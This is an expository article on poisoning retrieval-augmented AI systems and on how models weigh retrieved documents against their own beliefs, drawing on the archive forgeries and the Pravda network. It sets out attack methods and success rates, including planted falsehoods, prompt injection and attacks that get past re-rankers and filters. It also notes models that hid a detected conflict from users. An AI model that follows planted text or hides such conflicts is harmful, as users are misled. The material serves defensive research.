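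The forgeries seemed credible because they were in the archive. Kastenhofer's *The logic of archival authenticity* (2015) explains that archivists seldom test individual records. They presume that a record is authentic because of the records filed around it, and readers trust everything in the archive because they trust the institution. Archives have also guarded mostly against theft, and much less against people bringing documents in.

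A search index can also make a planted document seem credible. If an operator tells a model to answer from "approved company documents", the model has reason to presume that every passage it receives comes from one. If an attacker gets a single page into the index, the model may therefore trust it as much as the pages the company approved.

Physical evidence exposed the British forgeries. Dawn reported that letterheads supposedly from 1945 had been printed on a laser printer, which did not exist until decades later. Kastenhofer describes a pardon signed by Abraham Lincoln on which an amateur historian had changed the year from 1864 to 1865, so that it seemed to be one of the president's last acts. An archivist in Washington eventually noticed that the 5 was darker than the other digits. A model reading only a transcript of either document could not have examined the ink or print.

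### Falsehoods, instructions and honest errors

A planted document may contain a false statement, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive. It may instead contain an instruction to the model, such as to ignore the user and send data to a stranger. Security researchers call the planting of instructions prompt injection.

A rule against obeying retrieved text, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, does not protect against planted falsehoods, because a model that repeats a falsehood is using the document as a source rather than obeying it. Planted instructions are also easier to spot than planted falsehoods, since a document such as a fee schedule has no reason to address a language model.

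Honest errors and outdated pages can mislead a model. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, recall that Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on web pages. Consulting more independent sources often corrects such mistakes. It is less effective against an attacker who chooses a question in advance, writes several pages that agree on the answer and revises them to get past defences.

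### Retrieved and believed

A planted falsehood works only if the system retrieves it for the question it targets and the model then bases its answer on it. These requirements can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* and showed that an attacker could meet both. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 and became the starting point for most later work. In one test, the researchers planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The simulated attacker chose the questions and the false answers but could not read the collection or query the search component or the model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Five existing attacks tested for comparison stayed below 70%.

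Five planted texts can be enough to mislead a model, even in a collection of millions, because the model receives only the few passages that the system retrieves. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the same collection in *Who Taught the Lie?*, they planted five texts and the system passed five passages to GPT-4o-mini. The planted texts could therefore fill every place, leaving the model nothing to compare them with. The attack succeeded 96% of the time.

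The attacker must also guess what people will ask. This is easy for "Who is the head of this company?" and much harder for an unusual question about a contract.

### Attack and defence in 2026

Attackers now need fewer documents. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) reports successful attacks with a single planted document, even on questions that require several linked facts. Attackers also depend less on guessing the exact question. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 31 of 64 papers on attacks describe ones that target a whole range of future questions or records the attacker has not yet seen. Only 2 of 56 papers on defences address attacks that broad.

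Some early results exaggerated the danger to ordinary systems because the researchers had left out the re-ranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added one trained only on harmless text. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the small model Llama 3 8B.

| What the attacker planted | Without a re-ranker | With a re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% |
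| PoisonedRAG texts | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| A single document (two versions of one attack) | 85.8% and 85.0% | 3.0% and 27.2% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The re-ranker nearly eliminated the planted instructions but made little difference to plain disinformation. Presumably the instructions looked unrelated to the question, while a false paragraph on the right subject looked relevant. Yang and colleagues then designed a stronger attack that gets past re-rankers with a single document, so a re-ranker helps, but a determined attacker can overcome it.

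Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they don't show how often the best models of late 2026 would be misled by the same texts. There is still some reason for concern, because in the test by Ahmed and colleagues a single outdated document overturned most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers, and a planted document can look just as official as an outdated one.

### Controlling who may add documents

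An archivist would start by controlling what enters the collection. After the forgeries came to light, the National Archives promised cameras in its research areas. Those who build retrieval systems have given this stage the least attention. In their survey, Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers that begin by changing the collection and only four defence papers that act there. Two of those four trace bad answers after they occur, and the other two concern provenance and admission. The survey reports no success rates for those last two.

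Planted documents can be kept out of a collection only if someone controls what is added to it, as a company can with its own index. The company can limit who may add documents, log who added each one and when, and require a second person to approve any page that sets a price or a policy. These are ordinary record-keeping measures, close to what InterPARES asks of offices, but nobody appears to have measured how many attacks they would stop.

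Restrictions on who can add documents to an index do not stop an insider or someone with a stolen password. They also fail when the index automatically copies material from a site that outsiders can edit. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and a handful would be enough for an attack. Signed provenance would help identify who contributed a document, but would not show that its content is true. On the open web, no one controls who can publish, so systems that search it have to rely entirely on the later defences.

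### Filtering the retrieved passages

Filters work only if planted passages differ detectably from genuine ones. An early idea was to discard text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter against nine attacks on the collection from the original experiment, and it missed every planted text. A language model had usually written the false passages, so their perplexity under another language model was not unusually high.

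*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines several filters. One groups the retrieved passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. Another removes passages whose wording is suspiciously close to the question. In tests with GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions, these two filters together cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. On the first set, the share of correct answers under attack rose from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% achieved with no attack.

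The wording filter alone lowered the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%, whereas grouping by meaning alone left it at 33%. Because the system relied mainly on the wording filter, attackers who knew about it and changed their wording succeeded 32% of the time. An optional third filter, which uses a model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's existing beliefs, lowered this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

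That third filter is also limited because a model has no basis for rejecting claims about events after its training. When the researchers tested ten questions about such events, the filter rightly abstained on all ten and discarded none of the 50 honest passages. The other two filters removed all 30 planted texts, but reworded ones would have been harder to detect.

Grouping also works only when the system retrieves enough passages. With five passages, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, but with ten or more they succeeded 3% to 4% of the time. An operator who retrieves few passages to save money could therefore disable the defence without noticing.

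### How many planted passages can a vote bear?

Another approach limits the influence of any one passage. Xiang and colleagues have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, so that a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote.

The result of the vote is guaranteed if

correct votes − votes for the most popular wrong answer > planted passages

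where the votes on the left come from honest passages only. The worst an attacker can do is give every planted vote to the strongest rival. With ten passages, the limit depends on how many of the honest ones actually answer the question.

| Honest passages with the right answer | Honest passages sharing a wrong answer | Honest passages with no answer | Most planted passages the vote can bear | Worst-case result |
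|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 to 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 to 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 to 3 |

The vote can therefore withstand at most four planted passages out of ten, and only if the other six all give the right answer. One more planted passage in any row produces a tie. The last row is probably closer to real searches, where some passages are off the subject and a couple repeat an outdated figure. Because the calculation counts passages, the system has to ensure that a long planted page cut into four pieces doesn't get four votes.

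Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues extract the keywords from each separate answer, count each keyword once per answer, and have the model write its final reply from only the frequent ones. At their default setting for short answers, if all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two. Two planted passages are therefore enough to introduce a false name that no genuine passage contains. The practical protection may be much weaker than the theoretical limit of four, unless the operator raises the threshold and accepts losing more genuine keywords.

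The researchers calculated how often the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of ten passages. This was guaranteed for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news, depending on the model, and for 31% to 38% of such questions with short written answers. Attacks on the remaining questions might still fail. In trials with real attacks, the models gave the false answer at most 15% of the time. With five of the ten passages planted, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero, as expected from the calculation.

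Answering separately took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in these tests. It also works poorly on questions that require combining passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone is enough to work out where the film's director was born. On such questions, Bin Munir and colleagues found that a strict version of the method blocked nearly every attack but answered only 5% correctly. In a smaller test with a more lenient threshold, accuracy was 67% and attacks succeeded only 3% of the time.

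### Looking for passages that do not contradict each other

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, replaced the vote with a search for the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another. The model first answers from each passage separately. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that conflict. The system then keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. The model reads the passages in that group together to produce the final answer, which a keyword count doesn't allow.

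If the second model detected contradictions perfectly, the method would remove every planted passage as long as they made up less than half of the total, so the limit for ten passages is again four. When the second model makes some mistakes, the proof covers at most one fifth, which would be two passages out of ten. However, that proof is for large sets of passages, where the chance of letting a planted one through becomes very small, and it gives no definite guarantee for ten. The model that Shen and colleagues used was also far from perfect. It was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on one designed to be difficult.

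Looking for a majority can also fail when honest sources disagree. If a system retrieves a current fee schedule and two matching outdated copies, the largest consistent group is the outdated pair. The system should remove expired versions before it looks for a majority.

Shen's team uses search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting people who try to manipulate their results. Xiang's team, which shares several members with Shen's, had earlier refused to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Web search engines consider far more than a page's wording, so reaching the top takes effort, but an index that ranks by similarity alone lacks that protection. In Bin Munir and colleagues' tests on one set of questions, a planted passage ranked first for every question until the filters removed it. Operators can reasonably use rank to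 break ties between web results, but they should not do the same with a plain vector index.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

When the other defences fail, the operator needs to trace the failure back to the document responsible. The archive's investigators similarly found the other 24 forgeries by tracing the claims in the books back to the papers they were based on.

Zhang and colleagues' system, RAGOrigin, starts when a user reports a wrong answer.

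1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of five texts.
2. It asks the model to answer from one group at a time and notes which groups reproduce the wrong answer. It stops once enough groups have given a different one.
3. It scores each text in those groups for its closeness to the question and for how likely it makes the wrong answer.
4. It splits the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring ones as planted.

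Across nine attacks and five collections, the system wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest texts it examined and missed at most 1% of the planted ones. The attacks initially succeeded 69% to 100% of the time, but after the operator removed the flagged texts, none succeeded more than 1% of the time. An older tracing method also worked well against documents planted to produce false answers, but it largely failed against those planted to make the model refuse to answer. Those attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the operator removed the texts that method had flagged.

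Tracing assumes that users notice the error and report it honestly, so a planted answer that everyone believes never triggers an investigation. Someone could also report a correct answer as false to get a genuine document removed, a case the researchers do not address. Because the last step always produces two groups, it will flag some text as planted even when the model itself made the mistake. The operator therefore needs separate evidence that a document was planted before deleting it.

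The National Archives moved the forged papers from their original files into a separate series. An operator could likewise move a suspect document to a store that the model can't search. This stops the harm at once and lets the operator restore the document if the accusation was wrong. The log of who added the document may then help the operator find others from the same contributor.

### The Pravda network

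The best-known public dispute about planted pages concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish false stories in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them in 33% of their answers, and some cited the network's articles as sources.

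*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, reported much less alarming results in August 2025. Across the four chatbots tested, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The researchers attributed these references mainly to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few good sources, and saw little evidence that the network had successfully manipulated the models.

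The two rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts were leading questions or requests from someone who wanted to spread the story. That is a fair test of how a chatbot behaves under pressure, but it probably overstates how often an ordinary user would see these claims. The later study was small and, like NewsGuard's, covered only a few chatbots at one point in time.

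The data void explanation also fits how a vote among sources works. A few planted pages have to compete with many honest ones on a widely reported subject, but they may be the only pages a search returns on an obscure one, and then a vote or a filter that keeps the majority will favour them. The network can still do harm, because a publisher that produces enough false stories will inevitably cover subjects that nobody else has written about. But the explanation suggests that good pages on neglected subjects could prevent some of the damage, and that a model should be especially careful when all its sources on a contested claim are unfamiliar.

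### What a model can notice

Some signs of a planted document are visible in the passages, and others only in the system's records or on the issuer's site. The following list draws on the attacks and forgeries above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The passage gives orders to an AI system | Someone planted an instruction | The page is about prompt injection and quotes an example |
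| Its wording follows the question unusually closely | Someone wrote it for that question | It comes from a page of frequently asked questions |
| It contradicts several independent passages | The claim is false | It is the only up-to-date page |
| The named issuer's own site has no trace of it | Someone forged the issuer's name | The issuer has moved or deleted the page |
| It has an old date but entered the index recently | Someone backdated it | The issuer has just digitised its old files |

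Each sign is a reason to check a document further, but none is enough reason to reject it. The operator's software has to check for the last sign, because only the system's log shows when a document entered the index.

A fluent false paragraph under a plausible name may show none of these signs. Most of them reveal how someone planted a text, and a patient attacker can avoid them by writing an ordinary page, attributing it to an issuer with no public register, and choosing a subject on which few other sources could contradict it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, plain disinformation was the least successful attack without a re-ranker, but adding one reduced its success the least.

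The evidence then has to come from outside the passage. The journalist who investigated the British forgeries spoke of "the poisoning of the well", because other allegations about Britain's wartime conduct also rested on the forged documents and had no support elsewhere. A real operation to kill Himmler would probably have left traces in other offices' files, and a forger with access to 12 files could not have added those traces. When a model finds a surprising claim, it can ask which other records should exist if the claim were true, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or the other party's announcement, and search for them. If it finds none where such records are normally public, it should not rely on the document merely because it came from a trusted collection.

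## Weighing a document against what the model already believes

A document that passes the earlier checks may still contradict what the model already believes. If the model always follows the document, it can be misled. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) reports that the Google search answers that recommended glue on pizza also advised people to eat one rock a day, based on a satirical article. But retrieval is pointless if the model never follows the document, because it then can't learn anything new.

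### The odds rule

Suppose someone asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. The model's prior is that it is closed, and priors of this kind are right 90% of the time. A retrieved page gives Monday opening hours, and pages of this kind are right 80% of the time. With only two possible answers, the model can multiply the odds from each source:

odds of "closed" = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 9 × 0.25 = 2.25

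Odds of 2.25 to 1 equal a probability of 69%, so the model should keep its original answer, but with less confidence. If pages of this kind are right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 9 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.47. The probability of "open" is then 68%, so the model should switch to that answer.

The museum may also have changed its hours since the model's training. If a is the accuracy of the prior at training time and r is the chance that the answer has reversed since, the prior's accuracy today is

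a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

The table applies this to the page that is right 80% of the time.

| Chance that the answer has reversed | Accuracy of the prior today | Probability of "open" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 31% |
| 10% | 82% | 47% |
| 20% | 74% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

If there is a 50% chance that a fact has reversed since the model learned it, the model's prior belief carries no weight and it should rely on the document alone. Even a 20% chance is enough to make the model switch to the document's answer. An equally strong prior therefore deserves more weight on a country's capital than on a museum's opening hours, which change more often.

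The rule assumes that the model and the page make their mistakes independently. Under this rule, a prior that is right 90% of the time overall is right only 69% of the time when a page like this one contradicts it, so an overall accuracy rate can mislead. An operator who measures accuracy only on conflicts should use that measurement directly, because it already takes the document into account.

### From swapped names to coherent falsehoods

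The first experiments suggested that models trusted their priors too much. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers and replaced the answer throughout the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917 instead of Germany. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured

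memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A model trained on a general set of questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, while a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither and were usually wrong. The ratio of original to substituted answers rose as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

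Longpre and colleagues considered this a fault because they expected answers to match the retrieved text. They nearly eliminated it by adding altered passages to the training data. That training makes a model more responsive to new information, but it rewards the model as much for following a false passage as for following a true one.

How often the models answered from memory instead of from the document also depended on how they were trained. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorization ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another when models had received several passages per question in training. The models relied more on memory when the search found the answer less often, so they had evidently learned in training how much to rely on the search results.

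Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names had made the passages too easy to reject. For example, a passage that calls London the American capital but still mentions the Washington Monument is incoherent. They therefore recorded each model's own answers, discarded any it did not hold consistently, and had ChatGPT write new passages supporting a different answer. They then measured the memorization ratio, which is how often a model kept its own answer rather than switching to the one in the passages. When the models saw two such passages and none supporting their own answer, the ratio on questions about well-known and obscure entities was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

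When the models received one passage for each side, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But under the odds rule, two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, so the prior should decide. GPT-4's prior was poor, however. Without documents, it had answered only 51% of these questions correctly, so on average its prior should have had almost no weight. It kept its original answer most often on questions about popular subjects (80%), where its prior was probably better.

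ClashEval, which Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou published in 2024, altered the answers in documents by varying amounts, from small errors to extreme ones. Pham Van and Tran report that it has 10,942 records, 89% of them with an altered document. They say it showed that models follow a document more readily when their own prior is weak. The odds rule calls for this tendency, but a model can have it and still follow far too many false documents.

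### One false sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that much of the disagreement between these studies comes from comparing different situations. He put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong film director, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave it 98% of the time.

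The models resisted more when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn. The table shows how often they then switched to the false answer.

| Model | Least popular third of subjects | Most popular third |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

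Simply reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message had no such effect.

The instruction given to the models had the largest effect on their answers. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models gave the false answer every time they were told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. The three closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, were evidently able to reject the document's false claim but didn't do so by default.

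Every inserted sentence was false, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have accepted a true correction. Without the inserted sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so following it often replaced one wrong answer with another. A bare sentence placed before a question can also look like a premise that the user wants the model to accept.

### Resistance and acceptance

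A fair test has to include documents that are right when the model is wrong. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, ran one on 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. They first asked each question alone, then added a right or wrong claim and attributed it to a user or a document. Two of their measures matter most here:

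- resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when a source makes a wrong claim
- acceptance, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when a source makes a right claim

A model that ignores every source has a resistance of 1 and an acceptance of 0, and a model that follows every source has the reverse. In both cases the two rates add up to 1. Any excess over 1 therefore measures discrimination, the ability to follow sources when they are right and not when they are wrong:

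discrimination = resistance + acceptance − 1

Li and colleagues report the two rates separately. The results varied with the questions and the type of source. Average acceptance of right claims was between 0.78 and 0.90, but average resistance to wrong ones was only 0.31 to 0.41. Between two thirds and nearly all of the models were what the researchers call "impressionable", meaning that they accepted most claims, right or wrong.

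Most models gave documents more weight than users. A raw Llama model favored users, but the training that turns it into an assistant reversed that preference. When the claims were worded to fit the question, however, their source made little difference. A plausible explanation in the text may therefore outweigh the label that identifies its source.

An operator can use its own material to measure how often false documents mislead a model and how often true ones correct it. The test needs questions the model answers correctly without a document, each paired with a false document, and questions it answers incorrectly, each paired with a true one. If the test included only the first kind, a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score.

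### What is known of frontier models

Besides their tasks with false documents, Luo and colleagues gave a multiple-choice test to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They used only questions that all five models reliably answered correctly on their own, then added a passage supporting a wrong answer.

The models chose the wrong answer in most cases on every set of questions except the one with blatantly false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their prior beliefs most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict between the document and the model's prior belief, and those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in the explanation they gave the user.

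Luo and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging for OpenAI's models than Jeripity Venkata's. He tested a later model, GPT-5.5, but he included obscure facts and asked for no explanation. Luo and colleagues used facts the models knew and asked for a short justification before the answer. Either the choice of facts or the request for a justification could explain the gap.

Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so it is still unknown how well these models resist a single false or outdated document.

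### Calibrating the prior

The odds rule requires a calibrated prior probability. If a model is 90% confident in each of a group of answers, about 90% of them should be right.

Researchers estimate how firmly a model holds an answer in several ways. Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measure how much a model's answers vary when the same question is reworded. Pham Van and Tran have the model state what it knows six times and count how often each fact appears. The subject's popularity is also a useful indicator. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment with earlier answers, each additional unit on a logarithmic scale of Wikipedia page views cut the odds that the model followed the false sentence by about a third.

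He also tested whether the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, predicted resistance. It did not, and it had no correlation with popularity. But his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry rather than to the fact in question. For less stable facts, edits may be a useful sign of how likely the answer is to have changed. None of the other estimates measures that; for example, a model can give the same outdated answer six times out of six.

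An operator can calibrate the prior by asking the model test questions with known answers, grouping them by subject and by how consistently the model answers, and recording the share it gets right in each group. The model should answer without the document in its input, because reading a document changes what it reports as its own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran tested Qwen3.5-35B on questions it could answer correctly alone and found that, after reading a wrong context, it answered only 8% correctly, even though it was allowed to use its own knowledge.

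A system that is well calibrated on one kind of material may not be on another. Pham Van and Tran's system gave confidence estimates that were off by an average of about 3 percentage points on the questions they developed it for. On ClashEval, its confidence averaged 49%, but its answers were right 18% of the time.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can help a model tell right documents from wrong ones, or it can just make the model rely more or less on all documents. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a prompt with separate steps. It raised accuracy when the documents were wrong and lowered it about as much when they were right, which suggests that it mainly made the model rely less on documents.

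The table compares that prompt with other remedies. "Score" means the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. The studies used different questions, so only the direction of the changes is comparable.

| Remedy and model | With right documents | With wrong documents | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rely only on own knowledge, Qwen3-8B (Li and colleagues) | No loss of acceptance | Resistance up from 0.45 to 0.57 | Slightly better discrimination |
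| Prompt with separate steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Chen and colleagues) | Accuracy down from 84.9% to 67.2% | Accuracy up from 63.0% to 78.1% | Shift away from documents |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding, Llama-3.1-8B (Pham Van and Tran) | Score up from 55.7 to 66.8 | Wrong answers to questions the model knew up from 19.9% to 69.7% | Shift towards documents |
| Fine-tuning on right and wrong claims, Qwen3-8B (Li and colleagues) | Acceptance down from 0.92 to 0.65 | Resistance up from 0.18 to 0.67 | Shift away from documents and better discrimination |

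### Prompts and reasoning

Chen and colleagues paired each of 2,250 questions with its original passage and with a version that a model had altered, for example by changing a name or a date. Their prompt told Gemini to state the document's answer, state its own answer, compare the two, find the claim behind any conflict and then decide.

With these figures, it is possible to work out when the prompt pays off. If f is the share of right passages, the prompt gains 15.1 points on the share 1 − f and loses 17.7 points on the share f. The two balance when

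17.7f = 15.1(1 − f), so f = 0.46

The prompt therefore helps only if more than half of the passages are wrong, and in that case the operator should probably fix the collection first. Much of the gain on wrong passages came from the instruction itself. A simpler prompt, which told the model to use the passage but override it where it contradicted established facts, raised accuracy on altered passages from 63.0% to 73.5%. The researchers did not report how the simpler prompt affected accuracy on the original passages.

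Reasoning step by step without such an instruction left Gemini's accuracy on altered passages almost unchanged, at 63.7%, and lowered three Claude models' accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The separate steps raised the Claude models' accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

The written reasoning may not be what improves the answer. When Chen and colleagues inserted a statement into Gemini's reasoning that it would trust the passage and that there was no conflict, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78% to 28%. The same statement barely affected the Claude models. So when a model carefully compares the two answers in its reasoning, an operator can't assume that the comparison determined the result.

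In Li and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B, instructing the model to rely only on its own knowledge worked better, and the model still accepted correct claims as often as before. This is surprising, since the instruction tells the model to ignore the sources. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and the test used questions of common sense and arithmetic. A model can often check claims of that kind by reasoning, but it can't check a museum's new opening hours that way.

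### Contrasting answers with and without the document

Contrastive decoding changes how the model picks each word. The system runs the model twice, with and without the document, and favours words that the document made more likely. In context-aware decoding, or CAD, each candidate word has the weight

weight = (probability with the document)^(1 + α) / (probability without it)^α

where α sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.9 without the museum's page and 0.6 after reading it. With α = 1, the weight of "closed" is 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 and the weight of "open" is 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6. "Open" now has a probability of 80%, although the model had read the page and still thought "closed" more likely.

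The page lowered the odds of "closed" from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six, and the contrast lowered them by the same factor again. With α = 1, the method therefore counts one document twice. This makes sense if a model usually gives documents too little weight, as in the 2021 experiments, but most newer models give them too much.

A variant called AdaCAD adjusts α according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Pham Van and Tran explain that this can't settle a conflict between the model and the document, because the difference is the same whichever is right. They tested this on questions drawn from Wikidata, keeping the wording fixed and changing the context. With wrong contexts, Llama's average α was 0.375 when it had learned the answer and 0.367 when it had not. AdaCAD made the model answer wrongly in many cases where it would otherwise have abstained.

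*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates whether the model could answer the question by itself. That is the right kind of information, but in Pham Van and Tran's test this method scored 17.0 overall, compared with 27.5 for the same model reading normally.

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that contrasts documents with one another. It combines the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether a document contains enough information to answer the question with how sharply the model favours one next word after reading it. At each word, the system uses these two kinds of confidence to increase the influence of the most promising document and reduce that of a competing one. The method had the best result in 28 of 30 comparisons with other decoding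 methods.

The method addresses conflicts between documents, and its main test used invented company facts so that the model couldn't rely on what it already believed. Neither kind of confidence measures whether a document is true. A clear but false statement of the museum's hours could score highly on both.

### Training a model to discriminate

Among the remedies in the table, fine-tuning gave the clearest gain in discrimination. Li and colleagues trained two small models on questions with every combination of right and wrong claims from users and documents. Qwen3-8B's discrimination rose from 0.10 to 0.32 and Llama3-8B's from 0.11 to 0.24. Training on the same questions without any claims raised discrimination less, to 0.19 and 0.17.

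Both models also rejected more true corrections. Qwen3-8B accepted 65% of them, down from 92%. For questions about recent events, where the prior is weakest, these rejections could easily outweigh the benefit. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, and nothing in them had changed since the models' training.

The claims in this training came with no evidence of how trustworthy their source was, so the model could only learn to compare each claim with what it already knew. Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to fine-tune models on the credibility of sources, which would give the model evidence about a document's reliability to weigh against its own beliefs. The benefit would depend on where the credibility ratings came from, and a single rating for a passport office's whole website would not show that the office is a more reliable source on its fees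 than on vaccinations.

### Why a fixed rule loses somewhere

Pham Van and Tran show that the trade-off in Chen and colleagues' results is general. Suppose a system handles right and wrong documents in the same way wherever it is used, and let π be the share of its documents that are right. Its average score is then

score = π × (score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong documents)

This is a straight line. A rule that favours documents does well when π is high, and one that favours the prior does well when π is low. A system that knows π can adapt to it and do at least as well as any fixed rule at every value of π. None of the thirteen methods they tested did well on both right and wrong contexts. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that followed the context scored 64 to 72 when the context was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong.

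They therefore built a system that takes π as a setting. The model first writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the context, and a small trained component estimates how reliable each note is. A second component compares the possible answers, adjusts their probabilities for π, and gives an answer only if that answer's probability is above one half. When a quarter of the contexts were right, this system scored 45.3 with Qwen, and the best alternative scored 29.4. Its lead disappeared when nearly all contexts were right, because following the context was then the best policy.

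In the comparison across different shares, the researchers set π to its true value, but an operator would have to estimate it by checking a sample of documents. The system also needs a model with useful knowledge. Qwen alone got 60% of the housing law questions wrong, and on these questions the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the documents. On ClashEval with Llama, the system gave more wrong answers than right ones and scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5.

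An operator can apply the main idea without this method. They can estimate the accuracy of a company's approved manuals and of open-web pages from a sample of each, and have the system require a stronger prior to override the manuals than to override the web pages.

### Should the document or the model have the last word?

Some developers want answers to stick to the supplied documents. Longpre and colleagues assumed they should, and *FaithfulRAG*, by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, counts a model as unfaithful if it ignores the retrieved context or blends it inconsistently with its own knowledge. One argument for this view is that readers can check an answer against a document but not against a model's memory. Another is that a company's documents often contain facts that were never public, so the model's prior beliefs about them are useless. A model that disputes whatever it didn't learn in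 training will also dispute accurate reports of recent events.

Luo and colleagues argue for letting models object to documents that seem wrong. They consider a user who supplies a document without realising it is wrong, perhaps to draft an official leaflet. A model that had to follow the document would put the error into the leaflet without a warning. In their tests, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user is also least likely to notice. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Objecting also has a drawback, since the models occasionally flagged a conflict when the document was right.

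*Task Matters* questions the assumption that a model should always rely on the retrieved passage, and *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (2025) gives examples of why no single default suits every user. Answers to questions about current events depend on documents, tutoring may draw more on the model's own understanding, and in creative writing a user may deliberately supply a false premise.

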